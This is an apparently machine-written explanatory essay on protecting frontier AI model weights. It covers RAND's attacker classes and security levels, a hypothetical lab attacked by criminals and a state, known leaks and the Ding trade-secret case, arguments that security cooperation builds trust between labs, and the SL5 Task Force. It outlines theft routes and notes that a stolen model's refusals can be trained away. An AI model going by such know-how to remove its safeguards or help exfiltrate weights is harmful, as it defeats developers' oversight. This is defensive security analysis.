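# Bringing cybersecurity teams into frontier AI labs to protect model weights

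## What model weights are, who might steal them, and how protection is graded

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns by training on very large amounts of data. Developers store them as files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, therefore closely guard the weights of their best models. Governments also have an interest in protecting them, because some of these models may be able to help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons.

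Protecting weights takes skills that most AI researchers do not have. Labs have looked for those skills in their own security teams, outside firms, a task force that spans several companies, an industry body and government agencies. Since at least 2018, some people who work on AI policy have also argued that rivals who first cooperate on a limited, practical matter such as computer security will find it easier to cooperate later on the wider safety of AI. Judging either the security work or the cooperation requires some idea of what the labs are protecting and from whom.

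### The files and where copies sit

A weight sets how strongly one part of a neural network influences another, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them or more. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, also put frontier models in the terabyte range in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and expected them to grow substantially. Their size helps defenders somewhat, because a transfer of several terabytes out of a data centre is easier to notice than the theft of a document.

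The files hold the result of a model's expensive training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 750 words, by RAND's 2024 estimate. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from the files.

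A lab cannot lock the weights away, because it needs them to run the model. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a lab must protect them. During training, the weights sit on large computing clusters. Researchers then use copies to adapt and study the model, and other staff use it inside the company. Other copies sit on servers that answer customers' requests over the internet, and some customers run the model on their own premises. Many of these machines may belong to a cloud provider. At a careless lab, employees may also have copies on their laptops. Each copy gives an attacker another target, and a single poorly guarded copy can expose the weights even if the others are secure.

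After most data breaches, the victim can still limit the damage, for example by resetting stolen passwords or cancelling card numbers, but nobody can cancel a copy of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, makes this point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Hosting sites can take the files down, but motivated people will already have copies, and the developer cannot force later fixes onto those copies. Stolen weights would raise the same difficulties.

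The thief would also escape most of the safeguards. Request filters, monitoring and account bans are part of the developer's own service, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. Other safeguards are trained into the model, such as its tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons. A thief can undo these by training the model further on harmful examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

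A stolen copy loses value over time because it does not improve, while freely available models do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, a thief gains a head start of some months over people who wait for a comparable open model. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the model can do. A few months of use without safeguards could matter a great deal if the model has an ability that only the newest closed models have.

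### Weights, algorithmic secrets and outputs

Weights are one of several things an AI company can lose, and news coverage often conflates them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines another of these assets, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These secrets are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

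Weights and algorithmic secrets need different protection. Weights are large files that a lab can keep in a few guarded places. An algorithmic secret may exist in code, in a slide deck and in the memories of a dozen researchers, and some of the most important ones are short enough to pass on in a conversation. A stolen weight file gives the thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. The two assets overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

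Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it. This practice, known as distillation, copies some of the model's abilities without any intrusion into the lab's network. RAND includes distillation among the ways to attack a model, and the US government has accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. Strong protection of the weight files does little to prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the same service as paying customers.

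### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the field now uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, including a cross-company task force that has drafted a standard for the highest of RAND's levels. The paper draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats (theft, leaks or sabotage by people with legitimate access). One author, Dan Lahav, heads a private AI security firm, as Irregular's page on the paper notes.

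The interviews and published cases yielded a list of 38 attack routes. The list includes routes with evidence of real-world use, routes that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for based on cases that are not public.

The routes fall into nine categories. Four routes involve running unauthorised code, often by exploiting a software flaw. Some of these flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to the people who could fix them. Four routes start with an employee's credentials, four attack the access control system itself, and three go around it, for example through a bad configuration or a forgotten copy. Five are specific to AI, including distillation. Three reach isolated networks or pick up signals that leak from equipment, and seven depend on physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Three go through suppliers.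 The last five work through people, for example by bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate.

This variety is one of RAND's main findings. Money spent against one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, an excellent defence against hackers does not protect against an engineer who takes a bribe.

The authors then rated how feasible each route is for attackers of different strength, on a scale of 1 to 5. A score reflects the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Success means real progress towards the weights, not necessarily the whole theft. Repeated attempts raise the odds. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

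RAND sorted attackers into five classes and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A defensive measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, minimal permissions |
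| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, logs of all sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access | A narrow software interface to the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
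| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, hardware that shields weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

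SL3 is a large step up from SL2. SL2 mostly requires a lab to apply ordinary security measures thoroughly, and it doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, a lab has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or by controlling an employee's computer, so it has to reduce the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, a lab also has to stop relying on software at critical points and enforce the most important limits in hardware, which may require building data centres differently.

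RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level, or most of them. For SL5, it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about details of SL3, and disagreed more widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore closer to informed conjecture than the lower levels, which rest on broad professional experience. RAND offers the levels as rough calibration and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

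### One lab, two attackers

A hypothetical lab has put every SL3 measure in place. A criminal group of ten people wants to steal its newest model and sell it, and has several months and a million dollars to do so.

The group begins by trying to trick employees out of their passwords, but this fails because logging in also requires a physical key. It looks for machines with known flaws, but the lab installs updates very quickly. Even if it gets onto a researcher's laptop, there are no weights on it. The researcher can send requests to the model through a narrow interface, which has no function for copying the weights. The group might then bribe the researcher, but anything more sensitive would still need a colleague's approval, and unusual activity would set off an alert. Even if the group bought a single zero-day and got through one security layer, a second, independent layer would remain,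 and most criminals would look for an easier victim at this point.

Now suppose an intelligence agency wants the same model. It assigns 100 people for a year and spends $10 million, and it can call on the state's existing tools, legal cover and access to communications networks. Fast updates do not help against flaws that no vendor knows about, and such an agency may know of many. With one such flaw for each layer, it can get through both. The approval rule and the alerts are software too, so an attacker who controls the machines they run on may be able to switch them off or alter their records. The agency could also use slower methods, such as placing its own people in the company or tampering with equipment before the lab receives it.

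The defences that stopped the criminals still work as designed, but they fail against a state because it has the resources to break the assumption behind each one. These include the assumptions that the vendor knows about the flaw and that the hardware has not been tampered with. SL4 tries to remove some of them. A hardware limit on output holds even when an attacker controls the software, and an attacker needs more unknown flaws to get through four layers than two. The lab would also protect its logs in hardware and periodically test its employees' integrity. A top-priority operation with a hundred times the budget could still defeat all of this, which is why there is an SL5.

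RAND found eight attack routes that are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the state classes. A company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered these routes. The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters for existing labs because, in December 2026, outside reviewers still rated Anthropic and OpenAI as unable to stop a capable state.

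### The public record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since. Several incidents come close, but they differ in what left the company.

The clearest loss of weights was the leak of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. Meta offered the models to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It lists the French company Mistral as an arguable second case. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights outside the company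 and could not take them back.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker gained know-how but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

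Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took designs for the systems used to train models. The files covered Google's specialised AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports the prosecution's case that Ding moved more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023 while pursuing business in China. An intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though Ding was at the office.

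A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence proved the theft but did not show that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

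The case concerns weights only indirectly, but it is a good example of the kind of insider threat that SL3 covers. Ding had legitimate access and, according to prosecutors, kept copying for almost a year.

Smaller lapses followed in 2026. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours, and that some OpenAI customers briefly found unreleased models in a menu and tried them out. Those customers had no copy of the models, so OpenAI could end their access by fixing the menu.

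The absence of a confirmed theft offers little reassurance, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and nothing goes missing. RAND points out that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, and newspapers did not report the OpenAI intrusion until more than a year after it happened.

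The absence of publicly known thefts is reasonable evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but poor evidence about states. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen one, and that such a theft would have a one in five chance of becoming public by now. Having heard of no theft, this person should lower the estimate only to about 26 percent. Criminal thefts are more likely to become public, because a gang that wants to sell a model or demand a ransom has to make itself known. If a criminal theft would become public four times in five, hearing of none should lower a 30 percent estimate to about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but the contrast between them does not depend on the exact values.

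US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches, which gives some indication of what states can do. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. RAND also warns against judging safety by the price of an attack. If a new flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, the price may deter a criminal, but a state that already has the flaw can use it again for very little.

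### Why a lab needs outside expertise

AI companies employ some of the most capable software engineers in the world, but they cannot protect model weights by themselves, partly because research and security conflict. Machine-learning researchers want to open a model, change it and run the next experiment the same afternoon, and they want their colleagues to be able to do the same. Security at SL3 and above means fewer people with access and more waiting for approval. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same dispute over algorithmic secrets. Hardly anyone there denied that strict measures protect or that they are burdensome, but people disagreed about whether the protection was worth the burden.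 A lab in a commercial race has an obvious reason to decide that it is not, because waiting for approval slows its research.

Experience with state attackers is also scarce, even among security professionals. RAND notes that some senior security experts do not know of certain tools that states use, or assume such tools cannot work. In the later study, several participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded rooms and protection against leaking signals, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential. People who have spent their careers stopping criminals may therefore build a very good SL3 system and believe it is enough. For SL4, RAND asks for a team that has dealt with intelligence agencies, can find unknown flaws itself and has the authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want.

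Governments learn from their own spying which companies a foreign agency has targeted and by what methods, but they classify most of this intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI developers have no access to it and warns that private companies may lack the resources or information to protect themselves adequately alone. RAND concludes that reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community.

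RAND gives another reason for bringing in outsiders. An ordinary company can decide for itself how much theft to risk, because its owners bear most of the damage. But if a stolen model can endanger the public, one security team's misjudgement affects people far beyond the company, so outsiders need some way to check the team's decisions.

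## The proposal to begin AI cooperation with computer security

Many people who work on AI policy want rival developers to agree on limits, such as how thoroughly a lab must test a model before releasing it. Competitors who distrust each other struggle to reach such agreements, so some people have proposed starting with an easier, practical matter. Computer security is an obvious candidate because no lab wants its weights stolen.

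### The Foresight Institute's advice

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit interested in AI, cybersecurity and nanotechnology, holds yearly strategy meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The 2018 meeting dealt with coordination, especially between the United States and China. *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, summarises the meeting and lists about fifty participants. Six worked at leading labs, two each at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. The others included AI safety researchers, policy specialists, investors and a smaller number of security experts.

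The white paper advises developers and governments to "encourage early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes". This would set precedents and create infrastructure for later cooperation, such as frameworks and benchmarks that all sides already accept. Another goal was a lasting community of experts and decision-makers who trust each other and could coordinate quickly in a crisis.

Their example of where to start was self-driving cars, not computer security. They expected China to open zones for fully autonomous driving about five years before the United States, and thought the two countries could use the questions of liability and safety raised by self-driving cars to build "provisional bridges" for later talks.

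The chapter on security argues that many computer systems are "not only insecure, but insecurable", because the hardware, the operating systems and the supply chains behind them all have serious flaws. It recommends seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security, and calls on governments to disclose the software flaws they keep secret. It concludes that no effort at coordination can realistically succeed if it ignores its own vulnerability to cyberattack. This is a reason to deal with security early even if doing so builds no trust, because an agreement to hold back a dangerous model is worth little if somebody else can steal the model.

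The chapter on private companies found little collaboration between them, apart from a few joint papers and the Partnership on AI, a new industry body. It praised public commitments such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It also warned that if several labs are roughly level and learn exactly how capable the others' systems are, each may cut a little more safety work to get ahead. Sharing security information carries less of this risk, because a warning about an attacker reveals little about how good a lab's next model will be.

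A year later the institute met again in San Francisco. *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, the report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, quoted the earlier advice and applied it to contacts between Chinese and foreign AI developers. Brian Tse, of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, proposed four subjects for these contacts: accidents, misuse, racing, and a commitment to spread the benefits of AI widely. The developers could work through partnerships between labs, industry and academic consortia, and communities of experts. Other sessions looked for common ground in shared datasets and in uses such as monitoring crops. Alan Karp gave a separate talk on computer security, meant to teach AI researchers how fragile their computers were. The report therefore treated security as something people in AI needed to learn, and chose other subjects for the first joint projects.

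In July 2023 the institute gathered sixty researchers, engineers and funders, including staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, to discuss cryptography, security and AI (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, 2023). In 2025, after seven years of such meetings, fifty experts met in Washington to discuss "bridging the gaps" that evidently remained between the AI and cybersecurity communities (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, 2026). The agenda included securing model weights.

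### The argument step by step

Applied to security, the Foresight advice becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Every lab gains from better security, whatever it thinks about the dangers of AI.
2. Working on security together gives rivals contacts, procedures and some trust in one another.
3. Those contacts, procedures and trust make it cheaper to agree on harder matters later, such as delaying a risky release.

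The first premise holds for companies. An executive who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is absurd still wants to protect model weights that cost a fortune to produce. Labs may disagree about how much to spend on security, but they can exchange the details of an attack without first agreeing about the future of AI.

Cooperating on security could also plausibly make it easier for labs to cooperate on other risks. Before two competitors can share a warning, their lawyers have to agree on what each may tell the other, and the labs have to set up a secure channel and decide who monitors it at night. Once these arrangements exist, the labs can use them to share other urgent news, such as a model behaving dangerously in testing.

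The third premise is the most doubtful. Joint security work mainly connects security engineers, while chief executives and boards decide whether to delay a product. An engineer's good opinion of a rival may never reach them, or may matter little to them compared with a year's revenue. Duettmann and colleagues raised a related doubt about their own approach in 2018. They wrote that people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but that it is unclear whether they will when the stakes are very high and nobody can learn from a mistake.

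### When early cooperation changes later choices

A simple game helps in examining the third premise. Each year, two labs each finish a powerful model and decide whether to hold it back for more testing or rush it out. If both hold back, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 1, because accidents damage the whole industry. If only one rushes, it gains 5 and the other gains 0. In any single year, a lab therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does.

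Repetition can change that. Suppose that after each year there is a 45 percent chance of another one, and that both labs hold back until one rushes, after which both rush every year. A lab that keeps holding back gets 3 a year, for an expected total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 5.5. A lab that rushes immediately gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, for an expected total of about 5.8. Rushing is still slightly better, and holding back would match or beat it only if the chance of another year were at least 50 percent.

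Now suppose the labs also work together on security, and this is worth 1 a year to each of them.

| Situation | Expected total from holding back | Expected total from rushing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint security work | 5.5 | 5.8 | Rush |
| Joint security work, which ends after the year in which a lab rushes | 7.3 | 6.8 | Hold back |
| Joint security work, which continues whatever happens | 7.3 | 7.6 | Rush |
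| Joint security work, which ends after a rush, but rushing alone gains 20 | 7.3 | 21.8 | Rush |

In the second case, the security work changes the outcome because a lab that rushes also loses a useful partnership. The required chance of another year falls from 50 to 40 percent. In the third case, the labs value the partnership too much to end it over a release, so neither can use it as leverage. This is a problem for the argument, because the first premise says that security cooperation benefits everyone regardless of their other disagreements. The more they all benefit, the less believable a threat to stop cooperating becomes.

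The fourth case represents a race in which the winner might gain a lasting lead. To prevent a rush, joint security work would have to be worth nearly 19 a year, more than six times the yearly gain from holding back. If labs believe the prize is that large, years of joint security work will not change their decision.

Trust also matters in the second case. Suppose a lab doesn't know whether its rival is reliable and will follow the rule, or is an opportunist that always rushes. With these payoffs, the lab should hold back only if it is at least 69 percent confident that the rival is reliable. Suppose it starts at 50 percent. If reliable labs and opportunists are equally willing to share warnings about attacks, because sharing benefits both, a shared warning is no evidence of reliability and the lab's confidence stays at 50 percent.

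Sharing is better evidence of reliability when it could hurt the lab that shares. A lab might have to admit that an intruder got in and risk its customers finding out. If 90 percent of reliable labs would do this but only 30 percent of opportunists, seeing a rival do it raises the estimated chance that the rival is reliable to 75 percent, which is enough. Early cooperation can therefore change later choices if the gain from breaking the later agreement is not too large, and if either the early cooperation is risky enough to separate reliable partners from the rest or the partners can credibly threaten to end it.

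### Security as a way to slow the race

Another argument for security does not depend on rivals learning to trust each other. Jeffrey Ladish took part in the 2019 Foresight meeting and later joined Anthropic's security team. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim argued that keeping advanced attackers out of AI labs and their suppliers would reduce the danger by making it harder for incautious groups to build AGI with stolen work and by lowering the competitive pressure on the labs themselves.

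Suppose a lab is a year ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend six months on extra safety tests. If it trusts its security, it can run them and still release first. If it expects the rival to steal the model and catch up within weeks, it can't count on that lead and has a reason to release before the theft. One lab can get this benefit by improving its own defences, without any agreement.

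Ladish and Heim expected this to take extraordinary effort. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The servers run software such as the core of the Linux operating system, which alone has over 20 million lines of code. Attackers can also succeed with simple methods. In 2020 a group, probably including teenagers, took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates by manipulating a few employees. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish returned to the 2022 post and said the labs' security still fell short, though the problem looked solvable.

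Ladish and Heim also thought AI safety researchers could learn from how security specialists think. Engineers usually ask how to make something work, while security specialists look for ways it could fail under attack. For example, a developer who worries that a code-writing model may be dangerous might run it inside a Docker container, which is commonly used to separate programs on the same machine. Ladish and Heim said that anyone who considers this sufficient has missed the point. Bringing security specialists into a lab could improve its safety work even if the lab never speaks to a competitor.

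The argument about competitive pressure is limited because theft is only one way for a rival to catch up. Ideas also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, and some rivals will catch up through their own research. Security gives a leader more time only to the extent that theft would have been faster than these other routes.

### Theft and trust in strategy games

Games let researchers study how security might affect an AI race, since a real race can't be run several times. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and compete to develop AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. An outside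 specialist led the three main facilitators through a structured exercise to identify the patterns they had seen.

The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. Late in a game, cyber power often decided the outcome. Often one alliance led in AI research while the other led in hacking and could steal what it had failed to develop. Labs and governments sometimes pooled their defences against an expected attack, but the attack could still succeed on a dice roll. A successful theft in the last round changed the race abruptly and often led to escalation, which fits Ladish and Heim's view that poor security makes a race more dangerous.

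The players found restraint harder than joint defence. They agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements. When a team was about to deploy such a system, facilitators nearly always offered it the option to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew about the risks and had discussed them throughout the game. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over simulated years and then agreed on treaties with strict verification. Hasty negotiations near the end usually failed.

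These results support the advice to start early, but they do little to show whether security is the right place to start. They are also weak evidence about the real world. The designers gave each team a score for cyber power and included hacking among its possible actions, so frequent theft partly reflects the rules. Players also face no real-world consequences for rushing out a dangerous system.

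### The American and Russian nuclear laboratories

A closer historical test is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left Russia with hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet system had protected this material mainly with closed cities, armed guards and fear of the police, and many sites lacked modern sensors or accurate inventories. Inflation had also ruined employees' salaries, and American officials worried that one of them would steal some of the material and sell it.

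The directors of the US and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and their scientists soon began joint experiments in basic physics. Talks between the governments about protecting nuclear material moved slowly, partly because Russian officials did not want Americans inside sensitive sites. In 1994 the US Department of Energy allowed its laboratories to work directly with Russian ones. They began with demonstration projects, including one at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, then expanded to other sites. The teams installed fences, cameras, radiation detectors at exits, tamper-evident seals and computerised inventories, and trained staff to use them.

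The governments later took over the programme, and over two decades it improved security at well over a hundred Russian buildings. Many people had feared in 1992 that a large amount of bomb material would leak, but no such leak is publicly known. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the improved security, because Russia's economy and government also recovered.

This history supports the first two premises. Both countries wanted to keep bomb material away from thieves, and scientists who knew each other got into places that diplomats had not. However, the scientists collaborated on physics experiments, which required even less trust, before they worked on security.

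The evidence for the third premise is much weaker. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to let inspectors confirm that a sealed container held weapons material without learning the weapon's design. This was the kind of harder, politically sensitive problem that earlier cooperation should have made easier. The technical work made progress, but it ended in 2002 and neither country used the system. Relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and at the end of that year Russia told the United States it would no longer accept most American help securing its nuclear material. In 2016 it suspended other nuclear agreements. Twenty years of contact between the laboratories did not prevent this, though the equipment they had installed stayed in place.

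*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites an older case that turned out better, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists worked on methods for checking each other's nuclear tests. Two years later, the countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests. The experiment had addressed the problem holding up the treaty, which was how to measure an explosion in the other country. Early cooperation seems more likely to help with a later agreement if it produces something the agreement needs, although the unused inspection system of 2002 shows that a tool isn't enough without political will.

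Some differences between AI labs and the nuclear laboratories would make cooperation easier, and others would make it harder. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same country and under the same laws, so a diplomatic crisis would not separate them. But Russia in the 1990s was short of money, and the United States paid for most of the work. The Cold War arms race had also ended by then, whereas AI labs would have to cooperate during theirs.

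### Cooperation without restraint

Critics of the proposal can argue that security is easy to agree on because nobody has to give anything up, and companies can exchange warnings while still racing each other. If so, years of successful security work could make the industry look cooperative without bringing it closer to an agreement on releases. Leading labs have worked together through an industry body since 2023, so there is now some experience to judge this by.

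The objection holds for cooperation that requires little sacrifice, as the game above suggests, but some security work requires restraint. The access limits at RAND's higher security levels, for example, slow a lab's research. A lab that adopts such measures and lets outsiders check them accepts slower research for the sake of a shared goal. It also learns how to show a competitor that it has kept a promise, which it would need to do under an agreement about testing or releases.

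### Whether a secure leader would slow down

Ladish and Heim expect better security to relieve competitive pressure, but it also increases the reward for winning. A company may hesitate to spend billions on a model that others could soon steal. If the model is secure, the company can expect to keep more of the profit, which makes the investment more attractive. In the game, this would increase the gain from rushing alone. Rivals who had counted on theft to catch up might also spend more on their own research, and rival states might consider sabotage. In Intelligence Rising, the side that was behind quite often attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

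Good security gives the leading AI company the option of slowing down, but whether it does depends on other things, such as regulation and what its executives believe about the risk. Security gives a company that already worries about safety the time it wanted, but it also gives a company that cares only about profit a reason to invest more. Poor security is a bad way to discourage that investment, because it makes the model easier to steal, and thieves are unlikely to be more careful with it than the company.

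### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Measures that keep spies out can also hinder outside researchers, who need access to a model to test the developer's claims about it, and employees, who need to be able to report dangers they see. A company could use security as an excuse to block both. Leaks and espionage also give states a rough idea of what each other is doing, and a government that loses this information may assume the worst. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a military build-up, and suggested this was because players could do it in secret.

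Security and scrutiny conflict less if designers plan for both. An auditor can question a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of the weights. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance what the flights could reveal. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm only how much computing power a data centre contains. Bucknall and colleagues caution that even this carries a risk, because an inspector inside a data centre may learn what hardware it uses and how its owner protects it.

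### Sharing security knowledge with a rival state

The proposal is hardest to defend between the United States and China, because each government has reason to regard the other as a leading threat to its labs. American companies can help each other against Chinese intelligence, but the two governments have no common enemy among the most capable attackers. They mostly share an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists. If either government taught the other how to protect weights well, its own spies would have more difficulty stealing the other's weights.

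Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety research. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal sensitive information about other national technologies, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in something the two sides build together. The last two risks matter most for weight security. Explaining a defence in detail also helps an attacker look for its gaps.

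The paper compares four areas of work and judges shared protocols and verification methods to be less risky than shared infrastructure or joint model evaluations. It counts standards for securing weights among the protocols. Rivals could jointly study encryption methods for very large models, specify how security hardware should connect to AI systems, or find ways for a third party to confirm that a lab is well protected without seeing the weights. Each would keep its own defences to itself, as countries already do when they agree on international cryptography standards. The paper assesses the risks of each area but leaves the size of the benefits to later research.

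The proposal also cites a case in which sharing worked because it was so limited. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away anything about the weapons. A standard for protecting weights could be shared without giving away sensitive details only if it stayed fairly general, which would also make it less useful to engineers who have to stop a capable state from stealing them.

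## The Security Level 5 Task Force and its draft standard

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit project, has coordinated work since March 2025 on a standard for SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. American AI companies can share far more detail with each other than rival states can, and some of their security staff have helped write the standard. RAND's 2024 report had listed measures for SL5 but did not specify how to design a system that meets it. The task force wanted requirements that a lab could plan and build from.

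### The task force and its aim

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner led the task force at the start. Thiergart had run a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, that studied how countries could verify AI agreements. Reiner heads the Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that hosted the project. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart described a group of about 40 people from across the industry. The think tank's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a figure of about 50. By March 2026, the technical side alone had about 100 members, according to the draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

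The technical members include security engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and people from companies that run data centres. They work in groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. A separate executive group of lab decision-makers, chip suppliers and national security figures advises on direction. The draft's acknowledgements include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The draft also states that the people acknowledged do not necessarily agree with everything in it.

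This is close to the practical, early cooperation that the Foresight Institute recommended in 2018. Thiergart was also a Foresight fellow in 2024, and the institute's profile page for her, *Lisa Thiergart*, lists the task force under Foresight's AI security work in San Francisco.

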